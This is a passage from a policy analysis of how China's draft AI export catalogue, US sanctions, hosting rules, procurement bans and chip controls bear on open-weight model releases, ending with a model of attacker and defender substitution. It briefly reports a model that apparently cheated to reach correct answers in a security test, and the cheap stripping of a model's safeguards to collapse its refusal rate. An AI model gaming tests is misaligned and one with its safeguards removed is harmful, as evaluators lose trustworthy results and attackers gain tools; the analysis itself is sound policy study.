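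Moonshot therefore has to complete this procedure for a Kimi chatbot that serves people in Beijing. Uploading Kimi's weights for users abroad does not trigger the same duties, because a weights file is not a content service and the measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A company in Chengdu that builds a public chatbot on the downloaded weights must meet the duties itself, but one in Chicago does not have to.

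The measures give officials some indirect leverage. Moonshot needs their cooperation to do business in China, and they could make that difficult if it published a model against their wishes. But no clause makes uploading a model conditional on the filing.

### Export powers that predate the draft

Export law fits open-weight releases better, because it covers technology that leaves the country. The Commerce Ministry has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence, according to a guide for Chinese manufacturers on Mondaq. The ministry added entries for personalised recommendations and interfaces for interacting with AI in 2020, during the dispute over TikTok's American business and before large language models were a major export.

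Under the Foreign Trade Law, as revised in 2025, the ministry can temporarily ban or restrict the export of a technology that is not in the catalogue if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Officials could probably have used this power to stop Kimi K3 during the eleven days before its upload. They would have had to treat a public upload as an export, but few Chinese companies would have challenged that interpretation.

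### What the October draft covers

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft revision of China's technology export catalogue on 16 October 2026 and invited comments until 15 November. It would add 40 technologies, including 23 in AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

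The most important entry for open-weight models covers the core technology of large models, including weights, key checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code and architecture. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or "global leading" capability, meaning that it ranks in the world's top ten.

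Using figures from Epoch AI, ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four models had passed the size threshold, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, but none were from DeepSeek or Z.AI.

Developers can design around a limit on size. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters but, according to the company, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to a new design. The ranking threshold might still apply to such a model, because under the draft a model could need a licence if it ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, specialised skills, usage, training efficiency or even safety. The draft does not say whose rankings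 apply.

Other entries depend on training data. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category, and require a licence for models trained on "important data". The internet regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The licence requirement would not apply if the important data are lawfully public, or if they make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions, one of which is that the model does not reproduce them.

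The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described the size and important-data conditions as if a model had to meet both, which would make the rule much narrower. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate triggers, so a 3-trillion-parameter model would need a licence regardless of its training data.

The entries on hacking come closest to a test of how dangerous a model is. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports a proposed ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical systems. Exporting technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would require a licence. A general-purpose model that hacks well might fall under either entry, depending on its measured skills and what its developer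 designed it to do.

### The concession to open source

China's proposed export restrictions on AI would not cover technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper, according to a Commerce Ministry explanation reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). New open-source releases would get automatic licences, and developers could go ahead with the export almost as soon as they reported it. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through an API, app or website, because the ministry does not count that as exporting the model.

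Under the Chinese draft, as under the American rules, Moonshot would find it easier to publish a new model's weights for everyone than to give them to one customer in Munich, which would require an ordinary licence. But the draft still requires a legal step before publication, and officials could later make that step harder for particular models without building a new system.

Officials could also interpret "open source" narrowly. The ministry's explanation does not define the term, and Kimi K3's licence requires some large companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. If those terms did not qualify as open source, a similar model would need an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse.

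### Whether the next Kimi would need permission

Moonshot would now apparently have to register with China's Commerce Ministry before releasing the weights of a new Kimi model. Before 16 October, it could have published them without telling the ministry. The interim rule covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give model weights as an example of such technology, and an open licence lets anyone abroad use them. Akin cautions that the scope of the activities requiring registration remains unsettled.

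The registration requirement does not make developers seek permission to export. The ministry's explanation mentions no waiting period and no grounds for refusing a registration, and developers judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. According to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026), the form requires the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, purpose and estimated value. Some of these make little sense for a file that anyone can download, but ChinaTalk notes that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases.

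The table shows what would change if the draft became final as written.

| Release | Interim rule since 16 October | Draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, already published | None | Excluded as public |
| New 3-trillion-parameter Kimi, hosted in China | Apparently none | No licence |
| The same model, weights published as open source | Registration | Automatic licence |
| The same model, weights licensed to one foreign company | Registration | Ordinary licence |
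| The same model, trained on core data | Registration | Export banned |

A new Qwen model would get the same treatment. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which would easily exceed the size threshold. A smaller Qwen would need a licence only if it met another trigger, such as a top-ten ranking.

On 24 October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to The Business Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Under the interim rule, Moonshot should have registered before the upload, but it did not need a licence because the catalogue was still a draft.

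Two other developers had already completed the process. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) relied on a post by an account linked to the state broadcaster. The post described completed registration and open-sourcing procedures, so "approval" in the headline may be too strong. Exame notes that the post named no model versions, destinations or authorisation documents. But both companies finished within a week of the announcement, which suggests that registration is not yet much of an obstacle.

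MiniMax confirmed that its registration covered some recent models and some not yet released, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Chinese officials can therefore learn about an open release in advance, which American officials cannot rely on.

The ministry does not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, still described a draft whose scope was undecided. The wording could change, since the October text already reflected several company concerns about an earlier version, according to lawyers quoted in UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. Developers have an incentive to publish large models before the licences become compulsory.

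Z.AI's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 may be the first flagship models released under a final catalogue. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that GLM-5.5 might be delayed into 2027 and Kimi K4 until around the middle of that year. They blamed new American limits on computing power and measures against distillation. So far, American policy has probably delayed Chinese releases more than Chinese policy has.

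### Guidance for open-source developers and hosts

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, issued version 3.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants open-source model developers and open-source communities to work together more closely, strengthen the rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and clarify who has to prevent misuse. A hosting site such as ModelScope might follow this advice by requiring a list of known risks on each model's page.

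The framework is guidance and has no legal force of its own. A developer that disclosed nothing would face no penalty under it, nor would a site that hosted the developer's model. But TC260's guidance can become more binding in practice. Its 2024 document on basic security requirements for generative AI became the working standard for security assessments under the 2023 measures. The Commerce Ministry could similarly make risk disclosure a condition of an automatic licence, but has not proposed this.

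### Beijing's intentions

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". His next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by urging better protection against loss of control. Because of these remarks, Webster disagrees with some observers who took the call for openness as a decision to support open weights whatever the risks. The 2023 measures also give development and security equal emphasis. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

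China benefits considerably from open models. They put Chinese technology into products around the world and can bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They also attract investors and staff to start-ups that lack the chips to serve every user themselves, and their low prices put pressure on American companies. Webster infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

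He doubts that political dissent would change their minds, since the state already monitors online communication closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a clampdown. The October draft, published two months later, fits that prediction fairly well because it singles out AI-driven hacking.

Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting the supply of open models continue while making clear that it can shut it off. The draft also supports this reading, because it would bring the largest models under licensing but exempt open-source releases from most of the burden, leaving officials a power they could use later.

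Others expect China to become more closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) describes private talks since June in which the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The draft is much closer to light registration. But the case for openness is strongest while Chinese companies are behind and need to win users. If one of them took the lead, publishing its best model would give that lead away to rivals. The draft does not require closure, but it is not enough to dismiss the argument that China will become more closed.

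Safety is only one motive for the controls. The Commerce Ministry cites preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, also mentions protecting the country's economic and technological interests. It criticizes American investment rules, which it says pushed a leading Chinese AI video company to move its team and technology to the United States. ChinaTalk classifies the entry on large models as mainly about protecting intellectual property and the hacking entries as mainly about state security. It also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi linked intellectual property protection to state security, so Chinese officials may not see a conflict between the two.

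The triggers for large models suggest that safety was not the main concern in controlling them. If Alder were a Chinese company and Alder-5 had 500 billion parameters, no top-ten ranking and no sensitive training data, the model would need no licence under the large-model entry, despite its virology score of 68. A harmless translation model with 2 trillion parameters would need one. None of the AI entries that Akin or Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe depends on how much a model helps with biological weapons.

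Cybersecurity is the area where safety and state interests overlap most. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and said it aimed not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. The model scored 81% on the company's internal test, below the 90.5% of a similar version without the restrictions but above its predecessor. Moonshot announced this eight days after the draft, too soon for the draft to have changed the training data, but officials had been consulting leading companies for months.

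### How strong a Chinese gate could be

China's three export powers pass different parts of the six tests.

| Test | Interim registration | Draft catalogue | Temporary ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed technologies, as judged by the developer | Size, computing, rank, sensitive data or hacking use | Broad grounds such as national security |
| Timing | Before export, with no stated wait | Before export | Only if officials know in time |
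| Outside review | None required | Licence review by officials, perhaps none for open source | None required |
| Power to refuse | None stated | Yes for ordinary licences, unclear for automatic ones | Yes, with State Council approval |
| Sanction | Unclear | Fines and possible prosecution | Fines and possible prosecution |
| Reach | Technology leaving China | Technology leaving China | Technology leaving China |

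Together, registration and the temporary ban already come close to a binding gate. Officials learn of a coming release through registration and can use the ban to stop it. They would not need to show a breach of safety rules, as the European Commission would, or defend the ban against a First Amendment challenge. Outside review is the weakest point because no rule requires officials to have a model tested, by retraining it as an attacker would, before they decide. They could let a dangerous model through or block a safe one without good evidence.

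The formal fines are also poorly suited to free downloads. Under China's regulations on technology exports, an unlicensed exporter can be fined one to five times its illegal gains. If Moonshot charges nothing for the weights, both the gains and the fine may be close to zero. Serious cases can lead to criminal charges.

Informal pressure would probably matter more. After Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. Moonshot would be more exposed to such pressure than Manus, because it is still based in Beijing and needs to file its planned Hong Kong listing with China's securities regulator. Its founders would have good reason to obey an unwritten instruction, and outsiders might never learn about it.

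The controls might not cover models trained abroad. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China, and Moonshot rents much of its computing power in other countries. If it trained a model in a foreign data centre and uploaded the weights from there, the weights would never have crossed the Chinese border. Officials could reply that the design came from Beijing and that Moonshot exported it by sending its code to the data centre. The draft catalogue does not come under China's separate Export Control Law, which would avoid this argument because it also covers Chinese companies that supply controlled items to foreigners.

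China could therefore have the strongest gate of any state, at least over companies whose staff and business are in the country. Judging by its record, it would probably use the gate first for commercial and strategic purposes. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries, and in the cases of TikTok's algorithms and Manus, officials used their powers to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. China seems most likely to refuse a release on safety grounds if the model could attack its own infrastructure.

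A refusal made for commercial reasons could still help people abroad who worry about misuse, since it would keep the weights off the internet. But Moonshot could keep selling foreigners access to the model, and a smaller company could publish a more dangerous one without needing a licence.

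## What other countries can do about a model released abroad

Governments outside China cannot control how Beijing uses these powers. A state can forbid its own developers to publish weights if its laws allow, but it cannot forbid a release made under another state's law. When Moonshot uploads a model from Beijing, the US government can act only on people and companies within its reach. These include the sites that host the file, the cloud companies that run the model, the agencies that buy software built on it, and the makers of the chips Moonshot needs for its next model.

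| Lever | Effect on the release | Effect on spread | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | None | Slows casual users | None for people who have a copy |
| Gated downloads | None | Slows it until a copy leaks | None after a leak |
| Rules for cloud companies | None | Little | Limits use of the largest models |
| Sanctions on the developer | Might deter it | Might slow it, if they bind hosting sites | Limits paid services |
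| Procurement bans | None | None | Limits use by government and contractors |
| Chip controls | Delay later models | None for models already published | Limit computing in the target country |

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Hugging Face is an American company, so Congress could order it to take down a Chinese model. Congress did something similar in 2024, when it passed a law penalizing app stores and hosting companies up to $5,000 per user if they kept distributing TikTok under Chinese ownership. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, mainly because TikTok collected data on Americans that China might obtain. A model running on an American company's own servers doesn't have to send data to China, so the government would need a different justification.

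Removing a model from a hosting site would mostly inconvenience casual users, since the file would stay on Alibaba's ModelScope and other people could upload it again. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, so a modified model would get past that filter. In an industry letter opposing a ban on open weights, Microsoft (2026) conceded that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

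A gated download requires people to apply for access before they can get a model's weights. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly within about a week. A company that publishes weights to win users also has little reason to screen applicants.

Cloud companies are a better target, at least for the largest models. Few people own enough chips to run Kimi K3, so most users depend on a company that does. Uren (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. If Congress barred American companies from serving those models, law-abiding customers would have to switch quickly.

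An attacker could get around limits on cloud providers by renting chips without naming a model and loading the weights privately, or by using a provider in another country. More efficient models will also make these limits less effective. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, which would take up about 375 gigabytes at four bits each. A single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips could hold that, and a well-funded criminal group could buy one.

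### Sanctions

Being on the Entity List has not stopped Z.AI, which American officials call Zhipu, from releasing model weights. The list restricts what suppliers may sell to a company, not what the company may publish. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), an American developer reported in September that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Stripping the model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to the committees' figures in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

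Treasury sanctions would be tougher, because Americans generally may not do business with a blocked company. Sanctions could end Moonshot's American subscriptions and its licensing agreements with American hosts. But a company that downloads free weights may have no dealings with the developer. The committees found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, which both use Chinese models, had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

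The main American sanctions law also gives the President no power to restrict imports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Companies using downloaded weights would probably invoke the exception too, but it is unsettled whether weights qualify, just as it is unsettled whether they are speech.

Sanctions are therefore most useful as a threat before the release, and the threat grows as a developer earns more abroad. The more licensing agreements Moonshot signs with Western companies, the more it would lose by publishing a model that Western governments had asked it to hold back.

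### The House report and procurement bans

The two House committees published their report on 20 November 2026, after seven months of investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. It also reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed.

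Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. It estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost immediately. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Cursor has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

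Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. The committees so recommended a national programme to build American open-weight models, using public computing power and with federal agencies as early customers. That could reduce American use of Chinese models without a ban, but it would not restrict what Chinese developers publish.

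The committees also want the government to ban Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees would remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. A Department of Homeland Security order already bars DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems.

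A bill before the House, the China FIREWALL Act, would put part of this into law. Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced it on 1 October. It would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and, MeriTalk reports, stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. To comply, an agency would have to know which models are inside the software it buys, and Composer 2 shows how hard that can be. The committees recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product.

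A procurement ban can protect an agency from faults in a model it would otherwise use, but it does not stop attackers from using that model. The committees cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used a Chinese-made open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on DeepSeek at the banks would not have stopped the attack. Uren calls the committees' account of the risks to companies that adopt Chinese models "a bit handwavy", and the evidence on attackers is more concrete.

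### A general ban and digital sovereignty

The US government debated a wider ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to choose and control the technology it depends on.

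A ban's effect depends on what it forbids. An American ban on publishing would not bind Moonshot in Beijing. A ban on hosting would leave ModelScope online, and a ban on possession would require inspecting private computers. A ban on commercial use would be the easiest to enforce, because large companies have auditors and a lot to lose. It would fall hardest on companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash and barely affect criminal gangs. Brookings adds that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

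An American ban would also affect other countries. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten built what was then Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3, with some funding from a Japanese government programme. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Qwen. If Washington made Hugging Face remove Chinese models worldwide, developers in both countries would keep their copies but might have to get new versions from ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. That would make them more dependent on a Chinese company, even though the ban was meant to reduce dependence on China.

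Other countries would also have reason to distrust the American alternative. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that the June order on Fable 5 showed the US government was willing and able to deny foreigners a hosted model. A downloaded model would protect them from that. Sharma (2026) warns in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give weights away to sell the services around them, which creates a different dependence. Her warning is fair, but this dependence is weaker because China can withhold the next version of a model but can't switch off copies already downloaded abroad.

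Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes opening the American market to models from any country, but only if they pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Allies would find this easier to accept than a ban on one country's products. The test could become a binding gate for American developers if the law also forbade them to publish a model before it passed. For Moonshot, the test would only determine who could lawfully use its model in the United States, although the company might submit a model early to avoid losing American hosting fees.

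### Chip controls and the next model

Chip controls can affect a foreign model before its release, but only by making it slower or more expensive to develop. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

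US policy on chip exports has been inconsistent. By May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later halted shipments of the H200, the chip the administration had agreed to let it sell. Enforcement is also difficult. In July, a White House official alleged that Moonshot may have trained models on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

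The reported delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 suggest chip controls have some effect. But a chip shortage delays a harmless translation model as much as one that is good at hacking. It may also encourage open release, since a company without enough chips to serve its users can publish the weights and let others run the model. Chip controls are therefore more likely to postpone dangerous releases than to prevent them.

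### What governments have agreed

The United States and China could do much more together than separately, because their companies develop nearly all the leading open-weight models. So far, their agreements have been about promoting AI or managing its risks in general terms.

On 23 July 2026, the United States and China joined the other members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in a statement backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance". The statement encourages support for open-source projects and respect for security, data protection and intellectual property, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). A week earlier in Shanghai, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Homeland Security News Wire describes the organisation as a way to spread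 Chinese AI abroad, so it is unlikely to hold releases back.

Direct talks between the United States and China have moved closer to addressing AI safety. Financial Express' *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) noted on the eve of the September summit that Trump and Xi had both refused to slow AI development. After the summit, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reports that Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control. Neither government is known to have proposed a joint rule on publishing model weights.

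### What a shared release rule would need

Such a rule would need a common trigger, and the two countries are close to one. California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and China's draft export catalogue all use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. But ChinaTalk found that the released Chinese models fall below it, so the governments would have to agree on a lower threshold or on a test of dangerous capabilities. Hacking is the most promising capability to start with because both governments share an interest in limiting cyberattacks.

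They would also need to inspect each other's models. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 show that a foreign agency can test a hosted model before its weights are released. But a malicious fine-tuning test requires the weights, and Moonshot would be reluctant to send an unreleased model to the NSA. Secrecy matters less than usual because the developer plans to publish the weights within weeks. But if the inspectors refused the release, a foreign government would still have a copy of a dangerous model. A jointly run facility where inspectors could retrain the model but not copy it would avoid this.

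No such facility exists, and only Beijing has a registration rule that can warn it of a coming release. Amodei proposed in September that leading AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He said other parts of his plan would require coordination with governments, including authoritarian ones. Foreign inspectors with that much access could verify a lot, but both governments would worry about espionage.

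The United States and China would each need a way to respond if the other released a forbidden model. As with any gate on open weights, the penalty would have to deter the release in advance. The United States could suspend chip sales, and China could restrict exports of the rare-earth magnets that American industry depends on. Neither country has tied these measures to a rule on model releases. A permanent chip ban like the one in the AI OVERWATCH Act would leave the United States with no sales to suspend and less to offer in exchange for restraint.

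A deal between the United States and China would still allow a developer to move to a third country, as Manus did when it went to Singapore. The more immediate problem is that the two governments could not enforce a deal equally well. Beijing could probably order Moonshot to comply the same day. Trump could sign the same agreement and still have no clear legal power to stop Meta from publishing a model, unless Congress passed a law granting it.

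## Whether restricting some developers reduces risk when others release

Until governments agree on a common rule, any gate will hold back some developers while others publish. Many people in the AI industry think such a partial gate would do more harm than good. If the US government stopped Meta from publishing a model, they argue, a comparable one would soon appear elsewhere, and the people most likely to do serious damage would get it. They expect hospitals, small companies and volunteer programmers to wait longest for a replacement, so they think the gate would weaken defenders more than attackers.

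The substitution argument is that restricting some developers does little to reduce risk if people can get a comparable capability from another model or by another route. It is persuasive for some releases, but the evidence is stronger for some of its steps than for others, and two of them partly undermine each other.

### How soon a comparable model appears

The most careful measurements concern hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind hosted ones, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed by four months and DeepSeek V4-Pro by five. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek's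 model did worse.

These figures rest on only two new open-weight models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and none includes active defenders. It did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. The 2025 range comes from internal tests, and Commey notes that the institute has published no breakdown by model. AISI declines to predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

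Newer test results are mixed on how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. But Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests the model built complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, which was only four months older. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a vendor's trial in which GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model matched or beat five commercial models at finding planted flaws.

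Open-weight models do less well when an attack has many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 such scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but hosted models had started making similar progress eight months earlier. In Hacktron's *php2shell*, a security firm gave five models a working exploit to adapt to a realistic web server. Both hosted models succeeded within hours, and all three open-weight models failed. An open-weight model that is a good substitute for a hosted one in finding flaws can therefore still be a poor substitute in breaking into a company.

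A gate on American developers should be judged by how far the model under review is ahead of the best one that anybody can already download, rather than by how far it lags behind hosted models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a general-ability score of 323 for Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, when its weights came out on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had been available since 4 November. If a federal agency had blocked Ergo's release, most people who wanted it could have downloaded the better Chinese model instead.

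Blocking an American release at the level of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, might keep that level of ability out of circulation for a few months, or longer for complex attacks, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the hosted frontier by Raschka's count. The substitution argument is therefore much weaker against a gate that stops the leading developer than against one that stops a follower, where it is strong.

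A model's overall ranking can also be a poor guide to its dangerous capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models overall, but Moonshot removed cyber-related data from its training, and the model made less progress than GLM-5.3 in Hacktron's test. A reviewer would have to look for substitutes separately for each dangerous capability. AISI warns against applying its cyber figures to other fields, so they do not establish how soon a substitute for Alder-5's virology skills would appear.

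The argument also treats rivals' speed as fixed, though that speed depends partly on what the leading developers do. Dario Amodei writes in a post for Anthropic that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Distillation is possible even when a model is available only as a hosted service, but publishing the weights would make it easier.

### Which attackers would get it

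Commey divides attackers into sophisticated ones and opportunists. Sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary. If a state already has an adequate model of its own, a gate doesn't change what it can do and can only take tools away from defenders. Opportunists act only when a capable model is cheap and easy to get, so what they can do depends almost entirely on which models they can download.

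Price is not much of an obstacle for attackers. AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised model prices and leave out the attacker's time.

MacCarthy compares the argument that a ban would leave AI models only in criminals' hands to the same argument about guns. Governments restrict guns anyway, and MacCarthy thinks a ban would push dangerous models into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, where few ordinary users go. The comparison is imperfect because somebody has to manufacture each gun, while anyone can copy a file for free. It works best for opportunists, because removing models from hosting sites and cloud services would at least slow them down.

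It is very uncertain how many opportunists would attack if they could. In October 2026, researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, the software behind roughly 69% of websites whose server language outsiders can identify. Hacktron found plenty of scanning and attempted attacks afterwards but no convincing public evidence of exploitation at scale. It suggests that criminals may find it hard to turn stolen data into money without going to prison, or that the models they can use freely may not yet be good enough. Nobody has established which of these holds them back. A strong open-weight release could cause a wave of attacks if the obstacle is the models, but would change much less if it is the difficulty of making money without going to prison.

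### Commey's model of who waits

The claim that defenders lose more from delay is the hardest to test, and Commey has set it out most precisely. In this model, each group finds a substitute at a random moment, at a constant average rate of λ per year. If the original model stays restricted, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives everyone the model at once. What publication adds for a group at that date is therefore the model's usefulness to the group, q, multiplied by the chance that it would otherwise have had nothing:

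added capability = q × e^(−λt)

The table uses Commey's illustrative rates, a horizon of one year and equal usefulness (q = 1).

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | No substitute in prospect | Near 0 | Nearly 100% |

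Defenders gain more from a model's release than sophisticated attackers do, because defenders would otherwise have waited longer for access. Opportunists gain the most, because they would have almost nothing if the model were restricted.

Release can also help sophisticated attackers more than defenders. Commey's baseline assumes that the model is slightly more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), so attackers gain about 0.43 and defenders about 0.47. Attackers would gain more at one year if the model were more than about 28% more useful to them than to defenders. They would also gain more if defenders were the faster group. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82% of the model's value to attackers and 22% to defenders.

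To rank policies, Commey adds the harm from opportunistic misuse and from being unable to recall the weights, and the benefits of wide access. In the baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, permanent hosting is third, and release with minimal restrictions is last. Commey also tests 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Immediate release with safeguards ranks first in 43.6% of them, giving defenders the model first in 31.3%, and permanent hosting in 18.3%.

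Those percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent hosting was best in 32.3% of combinations, almost as many as safeguarded release at 33.4%. The amount of opportunistic misuse made more difference than the speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, although that speed gets most of the attention in public debate. Permanent hosting was best in only 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% of those with the most.

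Nobody has measured the inputs that would settle the matter. Commey lists six:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute;
- how long defenders need, and at what cost;
- how quickly access turns into working protection;
- how many attackers a public release would newly enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra defence comes from broad participation, and whether a model's help is cheaper to turn into attack or protection;
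- how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, and how quickly defenders can get an exception.

AISI measured the gap between two release dates, not the time a particular gang needs, so its figure can't substitute for the first of these.

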